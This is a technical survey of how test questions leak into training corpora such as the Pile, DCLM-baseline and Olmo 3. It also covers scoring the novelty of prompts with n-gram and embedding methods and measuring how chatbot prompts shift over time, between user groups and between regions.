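| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

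An earlier version of the paper reported slightly different figures for DCLM-baseline, including 27.7% for MMLU, 32.6% for ARC-Challenge, 0.2% for GSM8K and zero for Humanity's Last Exam.

Some of the zeros occur because the test is newer than the corpus. The Pile's text ends in 2020 and DCLM-baseline's in 2022, so neither could contain a competition held in 2024. Humanity's Last Exam is newer still, so its few matches in DCLM-baseline must be coincidences or questions taken from older text. DCLM-baseline contains more of the older tests than any single 2025 crawl does, probably because it draws on about a decade of crawls and keeps the pages that score highest for quality.

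The dirty share varied widely across the 2025 crawls. For GSM8K, it was 0.7% in April, 74.2% in May and 7.3% in June. For MGSM, which consists of GSM8K problems in several languages, it was 0.8%, 72.8% and 6.0% in the same months. In May, the crawler probably found a page or file containing most of the test, which it missed in the other months. In the January crawl, Xu and colleagues traced most of the GSM8K matches to a single dataset derived from GSM8K, which adds deliberate mistakes to the solutions to test whether models notice them.

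AIME-2024 has only 30 problems, so each dirty problem adds 3.3 points to its dirty percentage. Three were dirty in January, 12 in April and May, and four in June. One source of the overlap is the website Art of Problem Solving, which posts the competition's problems. If a developer trained on all six crawls without filtering them, the dirty share of each test would be at least as high as its highest share in any single crawl.

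### Whether the answer appears too

A copied question is more useful to a model if the answer is next to it. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort the dirty items into four groups, showing it each item with about 850 characters of corpus text from around the item's rarest matching string.

| Share of dirty items | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, and answer in the same form | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
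| Question, and answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

Unrelated matches mostly involve very short questions. "Where do you buy vegetables?", for example, matched a line of dialogue.

These shares could be too low or too high. They could be too low because an answer key at the bottom of a long page would fall outside the 850 characters. They could be too high because Xu and colleagues check the passages in SQuAD, not the questions, and the answers are phrases from those passages. A copy of a passage therefore always contains the answer, even if the question doesn't appear with it. SQuAD supplies 401 of the 1,737 dirty items in DCLM-baseline, so the 82.6% may overstate how many questions appear with their answers.

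### How the cutoff changes the result

The rules can disagree about a single item. Here are their results for the ferry problem if the corpus has one copy of it, with "ten" instead of "twelve", and each word counts as a token:

| Rule | Matching part | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any shared 13-gram (GPT-3) | 0 of 10 | No |
| Any shared 8-gram | 7 of 15 | Yes |
| More than 70% of 8-grams (PaLM) | 7 of 15, or 47% | No |
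| At least 80% of tokens, with mismatches allowed (Llama 2) | 22 of 22, or 100% | Yes |
| At least 80% of 50-character strings (infini-gram mini) | 2 of 12, or 17% | No |

The disagreement is just as large for whole tests. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short description, has no dirty items in DCLM-baseline, but 34.1% of its items are suspicious, so lowering the cutoff from 80% to 20% would raise its contamination from zero to about a third. The same change would raise MMLU's from 27.7% to 41.9% but SQuAD's only from 40.1% to 41.0%, because nearly all SQuAD passages are either copied almost whole or missing. LiveCodeBench's zero also depends on the cutoff, since 188 of its 880 problems are suspicious in the January 2025 crawl. Some of that overlap may be stock phrases from programming contests.

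The amount of text flagged also depends on the length of the n-gram. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024), raising n from 9 to 11 cut the share of flagged training documents from 3.48% to 0.54% for one dataset.

To choose between rules for flagging contaminated items, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* that a good rule should flag the items on which a model has an unfair advantage. They therefore subtracted the model's score on the clean (unflagged) items from its score on the whole test and called the difference the estimated performance gain. For example, if a model scores 85% on 400 flagged items and 60% on 600 clean ones, its overall score is 70% and the estimated gain is 70 − 60 = 10 percentage points.

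One study compared four matching rules on 13 benchmarks, using seven Llama 1 and Pythia models and their training data. Short n-grams worked best. For PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 67.9% of items had some overlap at n = 8 but only 33.8% at n = 10, and the additional items found at n = 8 increased the estimated gain in score from overlap. Counting only phrases that occurred more than once in the training data also missed items that seemed to matter.

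The best rule overall used only the longest match in each item. With it, 54 combinations of model and benchmark showed a significant gain, compared with 33 to 37 under the rules that added up all the matches. Adding them up can give a high score to an item whose pieces, such as "to make every square inch of the" in a maths problem, come from unrelated documents.

The best cutoffs were far below 80%. For the longest-match rule, they were about 10% for GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, and about 8% for MMLU with the Llama models. In the ferry problem, the longest match is 11 of 22 words, or 50%, so a 10% cutoff would flag it. With cutoffs like these, Singh and colleagues found substantial contamination of HumanEval, HellaSwag and Big Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, in the Pile. Infini-gram mini's rule finds no dirty items from any of the three in the same corpus. Singh and colleagues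 estimated that contamination raised the largest Llama 1 model's scores by 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard.

Those gains are hard to interpret because items that overlap with the web may be easier. On PIQA, GPT-3 did 3 points worse on the clean items, but a model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, so OpenAI's researchers suspected that the overlapping items were easier. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. They also choose the cutoff at which the difference is most significant, which tends to exaggerate it. Larger models gained more in about half of the comparisons, which is consistent with memorisation but also with easy items that only a fairly good model can solve.

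Other developers now use a language model to make the final decision about contamination. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses n-gram overlap and embeddings (covered in the next section) to find training text and test questions that are likely to match. A model then classifies each pair as a copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer or method, or only similar in style. It labeled about 3% of the pairs as severe contamination. That 3% can't be compared with the dirty percentages above because it only covers pairs that already looked suspicious.

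No cutoff is right for every purpose. One chosen to explain test scores may be too loose for finding copies. A researcher who wants to know how new a text is can report the whole distribution of match scores rather than choose a cutoff.

### Why test questions are a poor sample of prompts

Prompts typed into a chatbot usually stay in the company's logs, while tests get onto the web in several ways, so the 28.4% for MMLU is a poor estimate of how many user prompts already appear there. Liu describes four of these ways: test writers take questions from websites, other people build quizzes and datasets from the tests, papers and blogs quote sample questions, and some questions happen to match existing text.

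Test items also tend to leak together. One uploaded file can expose a thousand questions, as probably happened with GSM8K in the May crawl. Prompts can leak together too, mainly through public logs such as WildChat.

The prompt about Dorota's scorch mark is more typical. Its most conventional sentence, "Write her a polite email asking for it back", is only 44 characters long with its full stop. Every 50-character string that includes the start of this sentence must also include some of the text about the hob, so the prompt would almost certainly score zero. Aerni and colleagues found a median overlap of zero for recent human writing, which is a better guide to prompts like this.

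Some prompts resemble test items because students paste in homework and developers try models on well-known puzzles. If 5% of prompts are pasted questions, 30% of those are dirty, and 1% of all other prompts are dirty, then the overall dirty share is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 2.5%. These figures are invented, but they show that the result depends much more on how often people paste in questions than on the contamination of any particular test.

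Newly written tests can instead make the overlap between live prompts and web text look too low. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are meant to be hard to find on the web, while users often ask for very common things, sometimes in a standard template. The near-zero share for that test is therefore no better an estimate for live prompts than the 74.2% for GSM8K.

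## Measuring distance in meaning with embeddings

Embedding distance can link the prompt about Dorota's scorch mark to a forum post about a burnt worktop, which string search cannot do. But the scores are harder to interpret than n-novelty, because no particular distance marks where a text becomes new.

### How to build and search the index

The first step is to split the corpus into chunks, because an embedding network accepts only a limited amount of text at once. In their study of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models, Davydov and colleagues used chunks of 512 tokens. Neighbouring chunks overlapped by 50 tokens so that fewer passages were cut in half.

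The network then turns each chunk into a vector, usually of several hundred numbers or more. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a language model for manufacturing text, averages the vectors of a document's chunks into one. This makes the index smaller, but one odd paragraph in a long report barely changes the average.

Embedding takes most of the compute. Davydov and colleagues used about 8,000 GPU-hours in total, and their files take up around 20 terabytes. Once the index was built, scoring all the models' answers to one test took only 1.5 GPU-hours and 30 CPU-hours.

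Comparing an input with every vector would be slow, so an index narrows the search. One common design sorts the vectors into clusters and searches only those nearest to the input, so it can miss a close neighbour in a cluster it doesn't search. The developers of the manufacturing model used 1,000 clusters and a distance threshold of 0.15 to find near-duplicates.

To score an input, a program splits and embeds it in the same way as the training text, finds the nearest training chunks, and computes a number from their distances. It can also pass the best candidates to a slower, more accurate model, a step called re-ranking.

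### Turning distances into a score

The simplest score is the cosine distance to the nearest document, described earlier. One stray copy is enough to make this small. Using the distance from the input's vector x to its k-th nearest neighbour d_k instead shows whether the input has several close precedents:

1 − cos(x, d_k)

*Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (Safari and Babaei, 2026) measured the mean distance from each article's title and abstract to the ten nearest articles of the previous two years.

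A density estimate uses all N documents in the corpus and gives nearby ones more weight:

f(x) = (1/N) Σ exp(−(1 − cos(x, dᵢ)) / h)

The bandwidth h controls how quickly a document's weight falls with distance, and a higher density means a more familiar input. (A true probability density would need a constant in front, which makes no difference to comparisons at the same h.)

Suppose the corpus has five documents. Input A is almost a copy of one of them, while input B is on a common subject and moderately close to all five.

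| | Input A | Input B | More familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances to the five documents | 0.02, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.30, 0.33 | |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.02 | 0.20 | A |
| Third-nearest neighbour | 0.55 | 0.25 | B |
| Density, h = 0.2 | 0.228 | 0.280 | B |
| Density, h = 0.05 | 0.134 | 0.008 | A |

The nearest neighbour is the natural choice for checking whether the training text contains anything like the input. The other scores are better for checking whether the model trained on much similar text, though the density depends heavily on h.

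Mahalanobis distance needs no search for neighbours. It summarises the training vectors by their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely they spread in each direction:

MD(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

For example, suppose the training vectors have a mean of (0.5, 0.5) and two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1. The inputs (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) are both 0.4 away from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 0.16/0.04 = 4 and 0.16/0.01 = 16. The second input is more unusual because the training vectors vary less along the second coordinate. MD(x) also provides a density estimate, since half of MD(x) plus a constant equals the negative log-probability of x under a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same mean and covariance.

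In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) improved the measure by subtracting the distance to a second Gaussian fitted to general web text. If both inputs above are at a distance of 9 from general web text, their relative distances are −5 and 7, so only the first is closer to the training domain than to general web text.

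One test used a model that summarises BBC articles. Both the plain distance and the relative distance separated BBC articles from dialogues and Reddit stories almost perfectly, with AUCs above 0.97. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the AUC was 0.65 for the plain distance and 0.83 for the relative one. But with a translation model, the relative distance had an AUC of only 0.39 for legal text, which is worse than guessing. The legal text shared more of its individual words with the training data than any other test set did, which may be why every method failed to detect it.

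A single Gaussian suits a narrow training set better than a web corpus. If half of a corpus were recipes and half were court judgments, the mean would lie between the two, and an input unlike either could look typical.

### How new SmolLM's own writing is

Davydov and colleagues applied nearest-neighbour search to model-generated text. They chose SmolLM and SmolLM2 because their full pretraining corpora are public. They tested models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, with and without instruction tuning.

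For each generated text, they retrieved the 100 nearest chunks and re-ranked them with ColBERTv2. This model keeps a separate vector for every token, pairs each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, and adds up the similarities, so it can pick up details that a single vector per chunk loses. In more than 700 cases, re-ranking moved the second-nearest chunk into first place. It rarely moved a chunk ranked 90th to 100th into first place, so retrieving more than 100 would have changed little.

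They scored pieces of 50 to 500 tokens. Because raw similarity varies with length and subject even for human writing from outside the corpus, they divided each score by the median for such writing:

calibrated similarity = raw similarity / median raw similarity of human text

If a piece scores 0.6 and the human median is 0.5, its calibrated similarity is 1.2, so it is closer to the training data than typical human writing is. For open-ended text, the human baseline came from 1,210 Reddit posts and scientific papers in Dolma, which was not part of the models' pretraining data.

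When the models continued these documents from their first 1,000 tokens, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly higher. Without a prompt, both produced text closer to their training data, though longer pieces were mostly less close.

The researchers also scored answers to test questions, keeping only the correct ones because nonsensical answers can also be novel. Solutions to GSM8K's maths problems were close to the training data, probably because there are few ways to write out a short calculation. Rewritten texts were more novel, as were answers to TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. The smaller SmolLM2 models produced more novel answers than the larger ones, and instruction tuning increased novelty.

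The effect of instruction tuning is partly due to the choice of reference corpus. When asked the TruthfulQA question "How many people are in your family?", the larger SmolLM2 base model replied that it had no comment, which scored 4.18. The instruction-tuned version explained that it was an AI, which scored 0.52. Developers teach models this kind of reply during post-training, but the index covered only pretraining data, so this familiar reply looked new.

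The novelty ranking also depends on the baseline. With a different set of human answers to TruthfulQA, the two tuned SmolLM2 models switched places, although both remained more novel than the base models. To check the scores, one person judged which of two answers was more novel for each of 149 questions and agreed with the scores 83% of the time.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

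*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports a search for semantic duplicates of test questions. The researchers counted a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Under this broad definition, a training task to find the stretch of a list with the largest sum is a duplicate, because replacing each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1 turns the MBPP exercise into that task.

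The researchers embedded a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining mixes and all of Olmo 3 Instruct's post-training data. For each programming problem, they took the 100 closest texts from each of five datasets, and a separate random sample of 100 from the closest 0.1%. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each pair was a duplicate, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs it flagged.

The search found at least one duplicate for every MBPP item and for 75.9% of 468 problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The closest text was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so the result depends on how many of the closest texts one checks.

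They found no semantic duplicates for MuSR, in which a model has to solve a murder mystery from a long story, and the highest cosine similarity was only about 0.4. They found few semantic duplicates for the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, but the reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles. Olmo's developers have since fixed this.

Most of the duplicates in the programming tests were far from being copies:

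| How the training text relates to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm, different problem | 63.2% | 42.9% |
| More general version of the problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Paraphrase | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Different programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Other | 3.2% | 5.1% |

Standard decontamination filters therefore miss most of them. The best single filter, the search for shared 50-character strings used for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

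These counts are lower bounds, because the researchers searched only 1% of the pretraining text and judged only the closest matches. The judge also missed some duplicates. When checked against 190 hand-labelled pairs, it missed 30.4% of those in which the training text was a more general version of a CodeForces problem, and 16.5% of those for MBPP.

False alarms could instead inflate the counts. A judge that wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs would flag 63% of items if it checked 100 such pairs for each. But in the hand-labelled sample, the judge accepted none of the CodeForces pairs that were unrelated or shared only a technique. The second check should also have removed some errors, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the result.

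### What training on the duplicates does

To measure the effect of duplicates, the researchers trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct further on half of each test, then tested it on both halves. Other models wrote the semantic duplicates for this experiment. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the half with copies or duplicates in the training data, then for the other half. Ranges cover several versions of the training data.

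| Extra training data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | 65.3–68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

Training on semantic duplicates of half the items improved the model's score on the other half by about 20 points on MuSR and by 7 on MBPP, but did not help on ZebraLogic. Scores on related tests mostly stayed flat, which is why the researchers call the improvement shallow generalization. But the test paired with MuSR was so hard that the model scored near chance, so its flat score is weak evidence. The MBPP duplicates also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

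In a further experiment, the researchers added duplicates of half of the MuSR items to ordinary instruction data at a lower rate. Each item's duplicates made up 4 in 10,000 texts, which is the researchers' estimate of how many training texts duplicate any given MBPP item. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the MuSR items that had not been duplicated than versions trained without any duplicates. Olmo 3 showed no difference after five passes, and part of its later gap arose because the version without duplicates got worse.

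The researchers may also have used a higher proportion of duplicates than real training data contains. They searched about 350 million texts for each item, so a rate of 4 in 10,000 implies 140,000 duplicates of every MBPP exercise, which seems high. And because they duplicated 125 MuSR items at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training examples, so the models may simply have learned to solve this kind of puzzle.

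### Close in topic but not equivalent

A small embedding distance is not enough to show that a text is a useful precedent, because additional training on similar texts that were not duplicates had little effect on scores or even lowered them. In the programming tests, fewer than 1% of pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 but reached only 60–85% above 0.8, and a cutoff of 0.8 would have missed many duplicates.

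The shopping list with reordered items would have the same problem. A language model can judge the closest pairs, as in the Olmo 3 study, but someone first has to define what counts as equivalent.

Whether a text with the same meaning works as a precedent also depends on the model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) computed gradients for 1,000 web documents and altered versions of them, including translations into Chinese, French and German. A text's gradient is the direction in which training on it would change the model. In weaker models, the gradients for a document and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English documents, but in more capable models they were clearly more alike. Training on a German page may therefore help a large model with an English prompt but do little for a small one.

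### Corpus size and sampling

As a corpus grows, the nearest distance shrinks more slowly in spaces with more dimensions. If N vectors are spread evenly over a space with d dimensions, the typical gap between neighbours is proportional to N^(−1/d). For small gaps, cosine distance is proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls as N^(−2/d). Growing the corpus from 10,000 to 100 million documents would therefore cut the average nearest distance by 60% with d = 20, but by only about 2% with d = 768.

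Real text departs from this pattern in large samples. Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million documents from FineWeb-Edu and found that nearest distances fell steadily as the sample grew to about a million documents. Beyond 10 million, they fell much faster than that trend predicted. In a corpus of 44 million synthetic documents, the faster fall began in samples about a tenth as large, which suggests that synthetic text is less varied in meaning.

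Some of this shrinkage is useful information, since a larger corpus does contain more precedents. But a larger corpus also gives irrelevant texts more chances to land near the input. If each has a probability p of being closer than the right text, the chance that at least one of n irrelevant texts does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in ten million, this is about 10% for a million texts and almost 100% for 100 million.

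Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, added strings of random letters to an index of passages that answer Bing queries. With vectors of 768 numbers, a random string ranked above the right passage for 2.1% of queries when the index had 100,000 random strings, and for 7.0% when it had 100 million. With vectors of 128 numbers, the rates were 2.9% and 8.1%. BM25, which compares words, never ranked a random string above the right passage.

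Those were small networks from 2020. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that longer vectors keep improving retrieval on tasks like those the network was trained on, though with diminishing returns.

A distance of 0.2 means something different in a corpus of a million documents than in one of a billion. Safari and Babaei had this problem because the number of earlier articles grew each year. They converted each distance into standard deviations from that year's average, which made articles from different years comparable but also removed any overall trend in novelty.

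Another solution is to draw samples of equal size from each corpus, but sampling hides neighbours. If an input has m close neighbours in the full corpus, a random sample containing a share s of the documents misses all of them with probability

(1 − s)ᵐ

If a text has only one neighbour in the training data, a 1% sample will miss it 99% of the time. Even if the text has 69 neighbours, the sample will miss all of them about half the time. The full pretraining mix for Olmo 3 could therefore contain a few duplicates of MuSR items. The search of the post-training data, however, covered all of it.

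Kazdan and colleagues give a related formula for how often documents within a sample share a meaning. If the source has K distinct meanings, all about equally common, the chance that a document in a sample of N has at least one partner is roughly

1 − exp(−(N − 1)/K)

With K at 100 million, this is 1% for a sample of a million documents and 63% for a sample of 100 million.

If the comparison sample is very small, sentences from the training data can look almost as new as sentences from outside it. Barmina and colleagues compared sentences with only 10,000 random documents from Dolma 3. The mean cosine similarity to the nearest document was 0.464 for everyday sentences that do not occur in Dolma 3 and 0.489 for real sentences from other Dolma 3 documents.

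### The embedding model and the length of the text

Those figures came from the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With another model, bge-m3, the same two averages were 0.532 and 0.563. The order of the averages stayed the same, but sentences absent from Dolma 3 scored higher on average with bge-m3 than real training sentences did with Qwen3. A cutoff chosen for one embedding model therefore can't be reused with another, and repeating an analysis with a second model is a sensible check.

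Length also affects the scores. Longer sentences would have had an advantage when Barmina and colleagues selected sentences close to the training data, so they first subtracted the mean similarity of sentences of the same length. A passage's position within its chunk has a small effect too. Davydov and colleagues took a sentence from each of 9,518 documents, moved the chunk boundaries around it, and searched for the chunk that contained it. The right chunk usually came first, but its average rank was slightly worse when the sentence was near the end of the chunk.

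These effects are likely to be large for deployment inputs because their lengths vary enormously. A request like "Fix this" gives an embedding network almost no information, while an agent input of 20,020 tokens would have to be split into about 40 chunks of 512 tokens. Scoring each chunk separately and reporting the whole range of distances would make it easier to notice a short but unusual request.

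## How user prompts shift over time and between groups

The embedding scores above describe one input at a time. Researchers compare two whole sets of prompts to find out whether this month's prompts resemble last year's, or whether people in Moscow and Tokyo ask for different things. Seegmiller and Preum did this with WildChat in their LENS study. They found large shifts, and their models did much worse on prompts from groups not included in the training data. The shifts are fairly clear, but the drop in performance is hard to interpret.

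### Comparing two sets of prompts

MAUVE is a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when two sets of texts are more alike. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, use it to compare model-written text with human text, but it works for any two sets:

1. Embed every text in both sets.
2. Pool the vectors and sort them into clusters of similar texts.
3. Count what share of each set falls into each cluster. This gives two histograms, P and Q.
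4. Mix the histograms, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and measure how far each one is from the mixture using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖R) = Σ p ln(p/r).
5. Plot the point with coordinates exp(−c·KL(P‖R)) and exp(−c·KL(Q‖R)), where c is a scaling constant. Repeat this for values of λ between 0 and 1. The MAUVE score is the area under the resulting curve.

In the earlier example, homework prompts go from 90% to 10% of the total, and tax prompts go from 10% to 90%. If each subject forms one cluster, MAUVE is about 0.08 with c = 5 and 0.79 with c = 1. Pillutla and colleagues therefore attach little meaning to a single score and recommend using MAUVE to rank comparisons made with the same settings.

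They also recommend at least 1,000 texts per set, while the software's guide, *MAUVE*, recommends a few thousand. Smaller samples make the sets look more similar than they are. MAUVE can also miss differences between texts shorter than 256 tokens, and chat prompts are usually much shorter.

The delta score measures how typical the new prompts are of the old set. *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2023) defines the depth of a text as 2 minus its average cosine distance from the texts in a set, so central texts have a high depth. The delta score is the chance that a random new prompt is at least as deep in the old set as a random old prompt. Suppose four old prompts have depths of 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8, and two new ones have depths of 1.4 and 1.65. The first new prompt is deeper than none of the old ones and the second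 is deeper than two of the four, so the score is (0 + 2/4)/2 = 0.25.

A delta score of 0.5 means the new prompts are as central as the old ones, and lower scores mean they are more unusual. New prompts could still score 0.5 if they were just as far from the centre but in a completely different direction.

Another way to compare two sets of prompts is to train a classifier to tell them apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, label each text by its set, train the classifier on part of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest. If both sets come from the same population, accuracy should be close to 50%. With 400 held-out texts, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so 60% accuracy would be strong evidence of a difference. In their trials on machine learning papers, the test detected a difference every time the papers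 came from different subject areas, and wrongly reported one in 0.2% of trials where they came from the same area.

The researcher can also look at which texts the classifier places most easily, because it may succeed for a trivial reason, such as a template that appears in only one set. A classifier that counts words can only detect differences in vocabulary, so *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses a small neural network that can also detect differences in grammar and style.

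### Why a random baseline is needed

Two random samples of the same prompts will differ by chance. If 1,000 prompts from each sample fall into 100 clusters, a typical cluster has about ten from each, but it could easily have seven from one and thirteen from the other. A shift score therefore needs a baseline from random samples of the same size.

For LENS, Seegmiller and Preum took the opening prompts of about 479,000 English WildChat conversations, without exact duplicates. They divided these in three ways:

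- **Time:** 12 periods with equal numbers of prompts, which they call months.
- **User group:** eight groups, based on when a user first appeared and how many prompts the user sent per day.
- **Region:** nine places, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

This gave them 192 combinations of training and test prompts. They also compared 72 pairs of random samples. The table shows the average shift scores and the results of the model comparisons described below. BLEU measures how many short n-grams two sets share.

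| Comparison | MAUVE | Delta score | BLEU | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| User groups | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Regions | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The baseline is especially helpful for BLEU because even random samples score only 0.57. A score of 0.49 between user groups therefore indicates a smaller difference than it might seem to on its own.

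The delta score depends heavily on the embedding. Seegmiller and Preum embedded the prompts with each of their three models. With Llama 3 8B, the average delta score between time periods was 0.496, almost the same as for random samples. With Qwen2.5-14B, it was 0.405. The MAUVE scores for the same comparison were much more consistent, at 0.51 and 0.55.

The baseline also has a weakness. Its random samples contain prompts from the same people, whereas two regions mostly have different users, so some of the difference between regions may come from individual habits rather than location. Zhu and colleagues found that WildChat users do not converge on a common way of phrasing requests. The average distance between the wording of different users was about 0.156, while successive prompts from one user were 0.08 to 0.11 apart.

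A few prolific users could therefore account for much of the difference between regions. In Seegmiller and Preum's printed examples, both Pennsylvania prompts ask for a script about college sports, and two Massachusetts prompts ask for a "vividly detailed" story. Each pair may well come from one person. Language detection errors may also contribute, since one Paris prompt labeled as English is in French. Randomly dividing users instead of prompts would give a fairer baseline.

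### What the models lost

To measure the effect on performance, Seegmiller and Preum finetuned three base models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each of 27 sets of prompts and the replies OpenAI's models had given, producing 81 models. They compared each one with an "oracle", the same base model finetuned on prompts from the target group. For example, a model trained on Tokyo prompts answered 100 prompts from California, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of a model trained on other California prompts.

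The 81 models lost 73% of these comparisons on average, but results varied widely. Models trained on earlier prompts lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. With no shift and the same share of ties, the expected loss rate would be about 42%. The effect of time is therefore small on average, though it tends to grow with the gap between the training and test prompts.

Losses across user groups and regions are much larger than losses over time, and the measured shift doesn't explain them. User groups differ less than time periods on all three measures in the table, yet their loss rate is twice as high. Prompts from Tokyo and California are unusually similar for two regions, with a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average between time periods. The model trained on Tokyo prompts still lost 77% of its comparisons on California prompts.

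Overlap between training sets may be part of the explanation. An oracle for month 5 trains on months 0 to 5, and the model it is compared with might train on months 0 to 2, so they share much of their training data. Oracles for user groups and regions train on prompts from a different group than their comparison models do. These oracles may also train on other prompts by the users who wrote the test prompts, including near-copies made from a template. High-volume users sent many such near-copies, and removing exact duplicates does not remove them.

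Even so, a win rate of only 1% or 2% is surprising for a model trained on replies from the same OpenAI models. Seegmiller and Preum don't report a control in which both models train on random samples from the same group. It would show whether something else in the procedure favours the oracle, such as the order in which GPT-4o reads the answers.

The loss rate also differs from an error rate. GPT-4o had to choose the better answer even if both were correct or both were wrong, and it considered qualities such as depth, creativity and level of detail. If it slightly but consistently favored the oracle's style, a model could lose 88% of comparisons without making any more mistakes.

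These results also do not show that the prompts were new to the models, because they compare the prompts only with a finetuning set of 10,000 prompts, or 5,000 for regions, and not with the pretraining corpus. Large commercial assistants have much broader post-training data, so they should be less sensitive to which users supplied the prompts in any one set. LENS is more relevant to a small model that a company finetunes on its own customers' requests and then offers to a different group. Even in that case, the exact figures are a poor guide because WildChat's users are unusual.

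### What changes as a service grows

The mix of requests can change quickly in other logs too. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the purposes of conversations in the first and last ten days of their data. Their Bing Copilot data covers April to September 2024, and their WildChat data ends before September 2024.

| Purpose | Copilot, start | Copilot, end | WildChat, start | WildChat, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
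| Looking up a fact | 62.4% | 49.2% | 32.2% | 16.6% |
| Gathering information | 12.7% | 19.2% | 22.7% | 11.3% |
| Generating text | 6.1% | 11.6% | 22.8% | 55.3% |

These changes imply a total variation distance of at least 0.13 for Copilot and 0.32 for WildChat. Gathering information became more common on one service and less common on the other, so one service's drift doesn't predict the direction of another's. Removing templated conversations barely changed the WildChat trends.

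Most of the change came from people who joined Copilot later and used it differently from the start, while existing users mostly kept their habits. Usage changed about three times as much across the whole population as within individual users. A company that finetunes a model on its current users' prompts may therefore be poorly prepared for new users.

Individual users keep bringing new types of request. Zhu and colleagues counted a request as a new type if its embedding was far enough from those of all the same user's earlier requests. Among long-term users, the number of types grew by about 0.65 per conversation, while the number of ways they phrased requests levelled off at two to four. Requests that are new for a user may not be new to the model, but a user's familiar phrasing can hide a change of subject.

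More recent evidence comes from Microsoft. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, had a language model label requests by features such as intent, tone and expected output, so that nobody needed to read them. For each feature, they calculate

alignment = 1 − d/d₀

The score is based on d, the distance between the label shares in a test set and in real traffic, and d₀, the average distance after shuffling the test set's shares among the labels. A score of 1 means the shares are identical, and 0 means they match no better than chance. The overall score is a weighted average across features.

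An old, hand-written set of test requests for creating Excel files had an alignment score of 0.284 with real traffic from April 2 to 8, 2026. Two artificial sets sampled from that week's label statistics scored 0.90 and 0.92. An AI judge rated the product's accuracy at 4.29 out of 5 on the hand-written set but 3.71 on artificial requests that matched the traffic, so the hand-written set had made the product look better than it was likely to be for real users. Its low alignment score doesn't measure drift alone, because the set was meant to cover the product's functions rather than represent its traffic.

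### Text from after the training cutoff

Some of the shift over time comes from events after a model's training cutoff. *SoK* (2024) reports a test on collections that pair documents from a model's training data with documents gathered later. A classifier used only word frequencies to distinguish the two groups. It was trained on 80% of the documents and tested on the remaining 20%, and its AUC was nearly perfect for some collections.

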